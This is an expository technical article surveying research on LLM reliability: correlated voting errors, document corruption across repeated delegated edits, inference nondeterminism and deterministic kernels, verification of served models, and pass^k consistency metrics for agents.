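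Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models, each about 82% accurate, on judging how prediction-market questions had turned out. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69, and the vote was right less often than that. The models often failed on the same questions because the evidence was ambiguous or misleading for all of them.

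*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle on which voting fails altogether because samples share the same errors. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. Pushkin and Abbé put the full strategy in the prompt and called the model once per move, as MAKER does. The small reasoning model o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but from n = 12 upwards it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Usually it chose the right move but miscopied the row, leaving one piece out of a long run of identical letters.

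On such a move, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong replies agree, a single reply is right with probability 40%. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers that to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%. One move like this is enough to ruin the whole run, because later calls receive only the wrong position and no record they could use to recover the right one. Whether a long task is feasible can therefore depend on its hardest step, even when average step accuracy is excellent.

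Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when it seems unsure. It first collects n separate answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model generates sequences of eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted, then votes on the move in question, again requiring a lead of three.

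An earlier start can make a large difference. On one hard move with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini, the share of puzzles solved without an error was as follows:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
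| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

At n = 13, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as voting. Like voting, it accepts a wrong answer whenever all the initial replies agree on it. With GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial replies from 17 to 70 to make this rare enough.

Different moves are hard for different models, so votes from several models might help on this puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest giving every piece its own number so the model wouldn't have to copy long runs of the same letter, but they haven't tried it. The disks in Hanoi already have numbers, and with up to twelve disks o4-mini's error rate was no more than about 8% on any single move. A more direct solution would be to have the model choose the move and a program update the row, much as Lee's register does for the room swaps.

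## Editing a document twenty times: silent corruption in delegated work

A language model editing a recipe or a contract can alter a figure it was only supposed to copy without anyone noticing. In Towers of Hanoi, a short program can check that every disk is still on a peg and in a legal place, but recipes and contracts have no rules that would allow such a check. The risk is greatest in delegated work, where someone asks for one edit after another and doesn't check the document in between. The document is then the state, so each edit starts from the previous version, including any errors in it.

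In April 2026, Philippe Laban and two colleagues at Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives repeated editing. It has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the model should ignore.

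### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

One of the documents, which IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* describes, is a nonprofit's accounting ledger. The model first has to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense. A new session then gets those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger. The two edits together make a round trip:

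t = M(s, split)

ŝ = M(t, merge)

score = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original ledger, M is the model, t is the set of split files, ŝ is the ledger that comes back, and sim measures similarity from 0% to 100%. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so it serves as the answer key. Nobody has to write out what the split files should look like, which is why three people could cover 52 fields. This is a metamorphic test, like shuffling a ledger's entries and checking that the balance stays the same.

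Some edits destroy information. For example, sorting a ledger by amount loses the original order. In such cases, the instruction requires the model to record the order in an extra file, so that a perfect editor can still restore it.

A full run has ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each round trip starts from the output of the one before. Each session starts without any earlier conversation in its context, so a past mistake can affect later edits only through the document. In the running sum, the context also included the model's old answers.

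A model could get a perfect score by returning the file unchanged both times. To check how often models skipped the task, Laban's team had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 single edits. In 93.8% of them, the model had attempted at least part of the task. In 16.7%, it had attempted only part. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores are probably a little too high. A round trip also can't show which of its two edits caused an error.

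### Comparing meaning instead of characters

Comparing files character by character could easily rank a merged ledger with one wrong digit above a correct one that merely has different spacing. For each field, the team therefore wrote a parser, a program that turns the file into a structured record, such as a list of ledger entries, and compared the records instead. Each parser had to pass a test in which deleting K of a document's N blocks lowered the score to 1 − K/N or less. For instance, removing 5 of 50 ledger entries had to lower the score to 90% or less.

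The team compared several general-purpose measures with the parsers on 9,851 results and found them a poor substitute. When the returned document was about as long as the original, GPT 5.4's ratings were the best alternative, but their rank correlation with the parser scores was only 0.47. Measures based on matching characters or words penalised harmless changes. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The comparison assumes the parser scores are correct, but a parser can't detect damage to anything it leaves out of the record.

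### A few large losses

The 19 models tested lost an average of 50% over 20 interactions. The strongest three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% on average. Python was the only field where most models were ready for delegated work. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss below 1% there. Models also did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

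Severe failures account for most of the 25% average loss, so a typical document did not necessarily come back three-quarters right. About 80% of GPT 5.4's total loss came from round trips that lost at least 10 points each, and the share was higher for every other model. Such failures occurred in 55% of GPT 5.4's runs, 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The GPT 5.4 runs with severe failures lost roughly 48 points to them, whereas smaller losses came to about 6 points per run. A linear recurrent memory drifts steadily, but these losses are sudden, which makes spot checks less useful because several perfect edits in a row can precede a ruinous one.

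The kind of damage depends on the model. In the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it accounted for only 22% to 27%, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. A practitioner who spoke to IT Brew recommended checking word counts for documents that shouldn't change. That would catch many deletions, but it would miss a wrong amount in a ledger because the word count stays the same.

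Short tests were poor predictors of severe failure in longer ones. After one round trip, 15% of GPT 5's runs and 14% of Claude Opus 4.6's had failed severely. After ten, 72% and 50% had. Short tests could also mislead about the effect of document size. In a test of GPT 5.4 on five fields, documents of 6,000 tokens scored 98.7% after one round trip, slightly better than documents of 1,000 tokens. After ten round trips, the 1,000-token documents scored 91.4%, the 6,000-token documents 72.3%, and the 10,000-token documents 59.9%.

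Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Laban's team describes this effect of size as a snowball, but the loss was only about five times as large after ten times as many round trips, so the extra loss per round trip shrank. The related files that the model should ignore also did more harm over time. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 points after ten.

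### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip. If every round trip had preserved the same share, the compounding formula would give 0.943^10, or 56%, after ten. The actual score was 71.5%, and the other three models for which the team published the full curve also scored higher than the formula predicted. The last column shows runs in which the models had tools.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate of loss | After 20, measured | After 20, with tools |
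|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 47% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 38% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip but only 0.8% of what remained in the tenth, partly because later round trips often repeat an earlier edit. When GPT 5.4 did the same edit ten times, it kept about 87%, compared with 67% when the edits varied. Repeating a split and merge, for example, probably does little new damage because the first one already broke whatever that edit tends to break.

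Repetition can't be the whole explanation. Most documents have at least five different edits, so the first five round trips involve little repetition, yet by the fifth the loss had already fallen to 3.2%.

Differences between documents could explain much of the rest. Suppose GPT 5.4 handled two-thirds of the documents perfectly and lost 17.1% of each of the others in every round trip. The average loss in the first round trip would be 5.7%, as observed. After ten, the average score would be

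2/3 + 1/3 × 0.829^10 = 71.8%

which is very close to the measured 71.5%. In this example, no document's own rate of loss ever slows. The average slows because the fragile documents have less and less left to lose. Many other mixtures would fit about as well, and this one is certainly too simple, since it would level off at 67%. When the team continued to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% and was still losing content.

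Either way, the flattening curve is not evidence that the model becomes more careful as it goes along. Someone who keeps asking for new kinds of edits, or whose document is one of the fragile ones, should expect faster losses than those at the end of the curve.

### Tools and ordinary use

All four models did worse with the tools in the last column of the table, which let them read, write and delete files and run Python programs. Simon Willison, a software developer, was suspicious of this result in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. A model that reads a file and then rewrites all of it still has to reproduce every word, which Willison called "just round-tripping with an extra step". Coding agents usually have a command that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

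The objection is a good one, and Laban's team had said in advance that its harness was basic. The objection probably applies to some edits more than others. A replacement command is ideal for correcting one date, but splitting a ledger by category moves every entry. A program that copies the entries is safer for the split, and the models could already write one in Python.

Image models show the damage that regenerating everything can do. The team also tested nine of them on six photographs, with paired edits such as turning the leaves to autumn colours and back. None scored above 65% after one round trip, and the best score after ten was about 30%. These scores compare pixels and colours, so they aren't on the same scale as the text scores. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) includes a simpler test, in which an image model receives fifty requests in a row to change nothing, so any difference from the original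 must come from repeated processing. In another test, editors pasted ten objects into a photograph and then removed them one at a time. One editor also erased a parked car from the original photograph.

A broader objection is that few people ask a model to take a document apart and put it back together ten times. Laban told IT Brew that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". In its *Further Notes*, Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test with little human checking and says production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools, but it gives no measurements of how much these help. Ordinary use is harder than the benchmark in some respects, because real documents are often longer than 5,000 tokens and real instructions are often vague.

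Scores also depend on the model. GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. Later models presumably score higher still.

### Testing what an edit leaves alone

A test can also check whether a single, ordinary edit changes what it should and leaves the rest alone. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, do this with OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of the correct 20,075,477. The edit must correct the workbook, a chart in the presentation and the conclusions drawn from it, without changing the raw records or the figures for other states and months. An output passes only if it meets every such requirement.

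In September 2026, Wu and Wu tested three commercial products, including OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running a model labelled GPT-6 Sol. That model is newer than any in the DELEGATE-52 results.

| Product | Easy tasks passed | Medium tasks passed | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 of 50 | 44 of 70 | 0 of 50 |
| WorkBuddy | 43 of 50 | 37 of 70 | 0 of 50 |
| Doubao | 29 of 50 | 35 of 70 | 0 of 50 |

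Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible, a change many users would consider trivial. Other failures could do real harm later. In one spreadsheet, WorkBuddy reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the number it currently produced. The sheet still looks right, but the average will not update when the data change. In another task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the invoice comply with the rules.

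Each hard task involves three linked files, partial approvals and late amendments. No output made all the required changes, so preservation wasn't the only problem. Codex met about 44% of the update requirements, by weight. A score of zero out of 50 therefore covers a lot of partly finished work, some of which may be usable. The checking programs can also reject legitimate alternatives, such as an equivalent formula, and people have not yet judged the outputs independently. The 50 hard tasks are variations on only four business scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated tasks would.

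Even so, these results weaken the argument that the damage in DELEGATE-52 comes only from odd instructions and a crude harness, because finished products making one ordinary edit also changed things nobody had asked them to change.

### Limiting an edit to a few lines

Software can prevent some of this damage by restricting what a model may touch. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, describes such a system for scientific manuscripts written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The model sees the manuscript with numbered lines and may replace one block of at most 40 lines. The software copies everything outside the block unchanged. It then makes two checks before it accepts the edit:

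- The manuscript must still compile without a serious error.
- Every citation must already be in the bibliography, another list of sources or the current manuscript, and every experimental number must appear in the log of results.

If either check fails, the software restores the last good version. The two conditions therefore work as an invariant.

Yang first tested the mechanism with scripted repairs of 192 faulty manuscripts. Restricted editing preserved an unrelated sentence about a network with 12 layers in all 192, while rewriting the whole section preserved it in none. The rewrite script changed 12 to 16 every time, so the test does not measure how often models make such mistakes. All the rewritten manuscripts still compiled, so a successful compile is no evidence that the facts survived.

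A more informative test had a language model, qwen3.7-plus, propose the repairs. The software accepted 75% of its edits. The rest failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the edit format doesn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into comments instead, the software accepted every edit. But the share of accepted edits that fully fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%, largely because the strict check didn't count a commented-out defect as repaired.

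The checks don't guarantee that an edit leaves everything else intact. In the first round with the live model, about 6% of the accepted edits failed to preserve the sentence about the 12 layers. A 40-line block gives little protection in a very short manuscript, where it may include most of the text. The check on numbers confirms only that each number occurs somewhere in the log, so a model could swap the accuracy of a new method with that of the baseline and still pass. When an edit fails, the system rewrites the whole section so that the job can finish, which brings back the original risk.

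*EditPPT* (2026) applies the same idea to slides. It identifies the objects to change, edits them with a limited set of tools, and validates the result. Its experiments suggest that dividing the work between a coordinating model and specialised ones helps keep edits within scope, and that validation helps the system recover from damaging edits. The automatic scoring checks each object's properties, so it can miss new text that runs off the slide.

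## Sending one prompt a thousand times: why identical inputs give different outputs

A tester who catches a model damaging a document will want to reproduce the fault by resending the same request. With most hosted models, the second run may produce different text, even under greedy decoding.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) measures how often identical prompts give different outputs. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, using greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

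All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth and ended with the word "in". They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but from then on the model was continuing two different texts. Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions.

### Rounding and the order of addition

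Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens twice more, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 100 + 0.4 still rounds to 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The Vancouver Stock Exchange index lost small rises in a similar way when they were added in two steps instead of one.

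Three digits is close to the precision of many language models, which store their numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with a precision of between two and three decimal digits. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, usually add in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, then round the total to BF16. The rounding hides most differences caused by the order of addition. But if two slightly different totals fall on either side of a rounding boundary, they round to values a full BF16 step apart.

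### How other people's requests change the sum

A server saves time by grouping requests from many users into a batch and computing the next token for all of them together. The batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size changes a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. When the batch contains four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers from left to right. When it contains only one, the software gives each processor two of the numbers so that neither is idle, then adds the two subtotals. If the result of each addition is rounded to a whole number, a request with the numbers 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would give 100 in the larger batch and 101 on its own.

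A model computes sums of thousands of numbers in every layer, and the results can depend on which other requests the server is processing. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but each user controls only one of them and cannot see how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the random order in which parallel threads finish rarely explains differences in generated text, although this explanation is more common and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives it. When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. Finishing order matters only if a program adds each partial result to a shared total as it arrives, an operation called an atomic addition, and the programs that generate text rarely do this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance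 Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found an exception in one program for running compressed models, where atomic additions made repeated runs differ. In the same study, the content of the other requests in a batch never changed the result, although their number often did.

Deliberate sampling is a separate source of variation. A sampler draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which gives the same draws each time it starts from the same number, called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not remove differences in the arithmetic. If the arithmetic is also repeatable, sampled text can be repeatable. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated 512 answers at temperature 1 with fixed seeds and reproduced every one bit for bit in different batches.

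### From a rounding error to a different text

Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the scores changes which token is chosen only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same question at the token where the outputs diverge. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

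That looks like a large shift for a rounding error, but it may come from a single rounding step. The ratio of two probabilities at temperature 1 is the exponential of the difference between their scores:

ln(49.75 / 43.91) = 0.125

Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the two tokens' scores were in that range, they differed by one step in the first run and were equal in the second.

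The chosen token then becomes part of the model's input, and nothing makes the two texts match again. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of differing between runs, a 1,000-token answer would stay the same about 90% of the time, and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning only about 14% of the time. Real near-ties are not spread this evenly, but Yuan and colleagues found that they are common in reasoning models, which also produce the longest answers.

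### What this does to test scores

Yuan and colleagues ran each of four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The study later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. These are the standard deviations across set-ups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with greedy decoding in BF16:

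| Model | Kind | Accuracy (percentage points) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ordinary | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ordinary | 1.92 | 119 |

These are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was even larger. But the competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

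The texts varied far more than the scores. On MATH500, over 90% of this model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups. Its token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Xin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed only the server load. Across three load levels, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote different text for 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems and gave a different final answer to 33. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because gains and losses in correct answers nearly cancelled out, as they did when Faghih and colleagues reworded questions.

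Yuan and colleagues reduce divergence by using higher numerical precision. When they ran everything in FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged, but FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their system, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. Fewer than 3.4% of answers then diverged, with 34% less memory than full FP32. The order of addition can still change under LayerCast, but the resulting errors are too small to flip most near-ties. For tests that use sampling, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs and reporting error bars.

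### Adding in the same order every time

The alternative is to add the numbers in the same order every time. A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved batch invariance by rewriting the GPU programs, called kernels, for the three operations in a transformer that add up long lists of numbers.

- **Normalisation** rescales each vector by its root mean square, which requires a sum over all its entries. The new kernel always keeps that sum on one processor, even when a small batch leaves other processors idle.
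- **Matrix multiplication** produces numbers that are each a long sum of products. For small batches, standard software splits these sums between processors or switches to hardware instructions that add in a different order. The new kernel uses one configuration for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than the standard library.
- **Attention** sums over all earlier positions, so its result can also depend on how the server cuts the text up.

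Attention is the hardest of these because servers store results for earlier tokens in a cache and often process a long prompt in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 positions, with 80 positions in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 together, it needs only four, so the subtotals are different. The kernel can remove this difference by writing the new positions into the cache first and then processing everything in the same blocks.

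Long texts also require splitting a single attention sum across several processors. If the software divides 1,000 positions evenly among the free processors, the boundaries between pieces change with the server's load. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of each piece, for example three pieces of 256 positions and one of 232. With all these changes, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

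### What it costs

Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, 62% longer. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

Later tests found much larger slowdowns. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as normal. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why people use deterministic generation mainly for debugging and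 verification.

Several newer designs avoid most of the slowdown:

- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch with dummy entries to one fixed size, so that standard kernels always add in the same order. Computing one token for each of 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard software and 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels.
- Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the serving software picks a different kernel for each batch. Their system, Detent, fixes in advance the few values that determine this choice. Typical time per token was 8% to 11% above normal on average, provided the traffic resembled what they had tuned it for.
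- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels, one for a fully occupied GPU and one for the leftover work, that add in the same order. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the model, calls the overhead for generating text negligible.

Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to accept some slowdown. One program often generates answers while another recomputes their probabilities, and rounding makes the two sets of probabilities differ. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, the reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 during training with standard software, while a run with bit-identical probabilities stayed stable and reached 0.84. The test compared one run of each kind.

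### How well the deterministic modes work

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the program's own documentation, still labelled the feature a beta version in November 2026. Users turn it on with a single setting, on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel ones. The page lists the models that the developers have tested and warns that other models may not work.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the complete list of token scores from pairs of runs that should have been identical. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in every comparison under vLLM's deterministic mode. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list, they matched under one version of the mode in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of 90 where the server cut the prompt into different pieces. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed some comparisons of each kind on Gemma. Some of the mismatches occurred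 because Gemma has attention layers that use only tokens within a limited distance. The kernel used the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether that limit applied, and the result also changed how the kernel divided up the work.

Qin and colleagues built a serving program called Vosti and proved that it is deterministic. Their main invariant is that every cached value equals the value they would get by recomputing from the start of the text. A proof checker confirms that each step of the program preserves this invariant, and a separate tool checks that the kernels add in the same order every time. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for a program of 14,000 lines. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and covers only a single GPU.

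### Different GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. Tensor cores, the units that do much of the multiplication, add several products at once, in an order and with a rounding method built into the chip. NVIDIA does not document these details, and they differ between GPU generations. This is one way the scores of Lee's room-swap selector could have shifted between machines.

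Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three generations of GPU. With LayerCast, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three. Their own kernels avoid tensor cores, use only instructions whose rounding follows a published standard, and fix the order of addition. With these kernels, all seven gave identical bits on all three generations, and whole models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. The guarantee of identical results covers the matrix multiplications that use the model's weights, but not attention or the other steps.

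Changing the number of GPUs normally changes the result too, because each GPU adds up its own share before the GPUs combine their subtotals. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by adding the numbers in pairs according to one fixed tree, however many GPUs share the work.

### Replay and regression tests

Exact replay doesn't always require special kernels. Cankaya ran unmodified serving software and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were the same. Only the batch size changes while a server is running, and recording it takes one integer per step. Keeping this record doesn't slow the server, and it lets an operator rerun a disputed answer later. The method doesn't work for compressed models that use atomic additions.

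An auditor may not even need the same GPU. Cankaya's program, running on an ordinary processor, reproduced every bit of a full pass through Qwen3 4B. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did the same for matrix multiplications from three generations of GPU.

Repeatability also makes regression tests practical. These tests compare a program's output with a stored copy after each change. If the output normally repeats bit for bit, any difference means that the model, software, hardware or input has changed. Otherwise, the difference may just be variation between runs. Cooper and colleagues found that the input can change unnoticed. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of the answers seem to diverge between GPUs.

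A repeatable answer can still be wrong, as the Vancouver index was. Repeatability also doesn't make a model less sensitive to wording. Faghih and colleagues' reworded questions were new inputs, and a near-tie can resolve differently on each of them. Repeatability hides such ties, because a thousand identical answers about Feynman contain no more information than one. To learn how fragile an answer is, a tester has to vary the wording or the seed. Agents also vary for other reasons, such as changes in the tools and websites they use, so their success rates over repeated runs must be measured separately.

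### Checking which model a provider ran

Customers of a hosted model have another reason to want replay, since they cannot see what the provider is running. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite tests in which some companies' hosted versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched the developer's only 61% to 72% of the time on broad measures of tool use. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. A provider could also save money by quietly serving a smaller or more heavily compressed model.

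Karvonen and colleagues check for this without exact replay. The provider and the checker use the same seed to add identical random noise to the token scores, and on average they choose the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token scored below its own choice. A different model produces much larger gaps than rounding does. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as a slightly higher temperature, were harder to detect when the provider and checker used different GPUs.

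This method requires a copy of the model, which customers of closed models don't have. A model's ordinary text is weak evidence of its source. In a test reported in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a text classifier picked the right provider out of nine 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The classifier detected compression almost perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter model but did no better than chance on an 8-billion-parameter one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) adds that a provider who overstates the number of tokens it bills for leaves no trace in the text.

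A cryptographic proof could let a provider show what it ran without revealing the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider publish a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule. For each answer, the provider then proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment, within rounding error. The serving software doesn't have to be deterministic.

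Producing a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that these settings are enough to catch the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model for a whole request. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

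## Running the same agent again: measures of consistent success

Even if the arithmetic is exact, an agent's results vary with the tools, websites and customers it deals with. Developers therefore run an agent several times on each task and count the successes.

There are three common ways to summarise the counts. Suppose an agent has a chance p_i of completing task i on any one attempt, independently of its other attempts. Then

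average success = mean of p_i

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

pass^k = mean of p_i^k

where each mean is over all tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on all three. An agent with a 50% chance on every task also has an average of 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

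Pass@k is useful when something, such as a programmer's tests, can identify a successful attempt. It is of little use to an airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund many times, because every failed attempt affects a customer. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this kind of work in 2024 as part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent acts as a customer-service worker who must follow a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

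Raising an agent's observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, for example, cubing 80% gives a pass^3 of 51%. The usual estimate is the fraction of possible groups of three runs that contain no failure. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 40%.

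### Always solved, never solved or uncertain

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) report all three measures for 12 recent models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. They based the tasks on clusters of real requests to personal assistants. Each task comes with a folder of typically almost 200 realistic files, some of them out of date or contradictory. Every model tried every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five harnesses.

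GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts in 75.1% of cases, and all three times in 48.8%. (A case here is one task in one harness at one level of effort.) If every case had the same independent 62.5% chance of success, the results would have been very different:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7%

pass^3 = 0.625³ = 24.4%

The three published figures also determine how often Astra succeeded exactly once or twice:

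| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every case had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra's three attempts all had the same result in about 74% of cases, compared with 30% if every case had the same chance of success. Most of its failures therefore come from cases that it fails repeatedly. Retrying after a failure helps less than the average success rate suggests, and a success is more likely to be repeated.

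Three successes do not show that an agent will always solve a task, because an agent with a 56% chance of success would succeed three times in a row about 18% of the time. Astra's figures fit a simple mixture in which 42% of cases always succeed, 22% never do, and the remaining 36% succeed 56% of the time. A beta distribution, in which the chances are spread smoothly between 0 and 1 with most of them near the two ends, fits almost as well, to within about 0.3 percentage points. In 100 attempts per case, Astra would succeed every time in 42% of cases under the simple mixture, but in 22% under the smooth spread. Three attempts per case are too few to tell which is closer to the truth.

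Two models with similar averages can differ in consistency. In OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49.3% and Muse Wonder Full 48.7%, but Opus succeeded on all three attempts in 32.3% of cases and Muse in 24.3%. Overall scores don't show this difference because they change little between runs. Koc and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 2.0 points across the scores from the first, second and third attempts.

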